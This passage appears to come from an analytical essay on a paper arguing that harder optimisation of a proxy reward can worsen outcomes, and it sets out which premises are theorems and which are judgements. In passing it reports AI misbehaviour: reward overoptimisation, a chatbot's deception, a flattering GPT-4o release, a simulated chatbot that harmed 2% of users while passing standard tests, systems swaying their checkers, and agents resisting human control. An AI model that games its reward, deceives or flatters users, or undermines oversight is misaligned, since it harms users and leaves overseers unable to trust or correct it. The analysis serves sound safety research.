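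The argument begins with the gap between a training objective and what the trained model does. This gap is the sum of three errors, which arise because the model may be too small to represent the best solution, its data are only a sample of the world, and training ends before it finds the best solution available. A second gap separates the training objective from what the developers wanted. The argument then applies the results about heavy and light tails to the two gaps combined. The table separates proved mathematical results from the paper's judgements about what is likely.

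| Premise | Status |
|---|---|
| The first gap splits into three errors, none of them below zero | Theorem |
| All three errors are above zero in practice | Judgement, with strong support |
| No formal objective fully captures what developers want | Judgement |
| Optimising harder does harm if the discrepancy has a heavy enough tail | Theorem for particular families of distributions |
| General-purpose AI is in this situation by default | Judgement, which the paper calls plausible |
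| Nobody can locate the breaking point in advance | Judgement, since the goal has no formal definition |
| Strongly optimised agents will come to resist human control | Judgement, which other researchers dispute |

The step from the fourth premise to the fifth is the weakest. The paper argues that human preferences are complex and a proxy leaves many of them unconstrained, so the discrepancy can grow in many directions. This makes large errors possible, but it doesn't show that the errors have a heavier tail than the benefits. The reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested seemed to have light tails, but quality still fell in Gao and colleagues' experiment, which shows that light tails are not enough for safety.

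Developers don't need to predict the point at which optimising a proxy starts to make outcomes worse if they can recognise it when they reach it. People can judge whether particular outcomes are good without a formal definition of good. Karwowski and colleagues propose using such judgements to estimate how far a proxy is from the true reward, and Liang and colleagues' participants detected a chatbot's deception once they knew what they had bought. A developer could optimise a little, check with people, and continue only while the results improve. A fixed limit has no advantage here, because choosing one also requires some idea of where outcomes start to get worse. Restricting the policy model's size may not help much either, since it made little difference to where that point fell in Gao and colleagues' experiment.

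This reply is convincing for a system whose failures people can see and reverse, as when OpenAI began withdrawing the flattering version of GPT-4o after four days. The reply is less convincing where the harm is hidden or permanent. The simulated chatbot that targeted 2% of users looked slightly safer than the original on standard tests, and a system that could influence the people checking it could make their judgements unreliable. If the first serious failure would be irreversible, checking after each step would be too late, and a developer would need to set a limit without knowing exactly where it should be.
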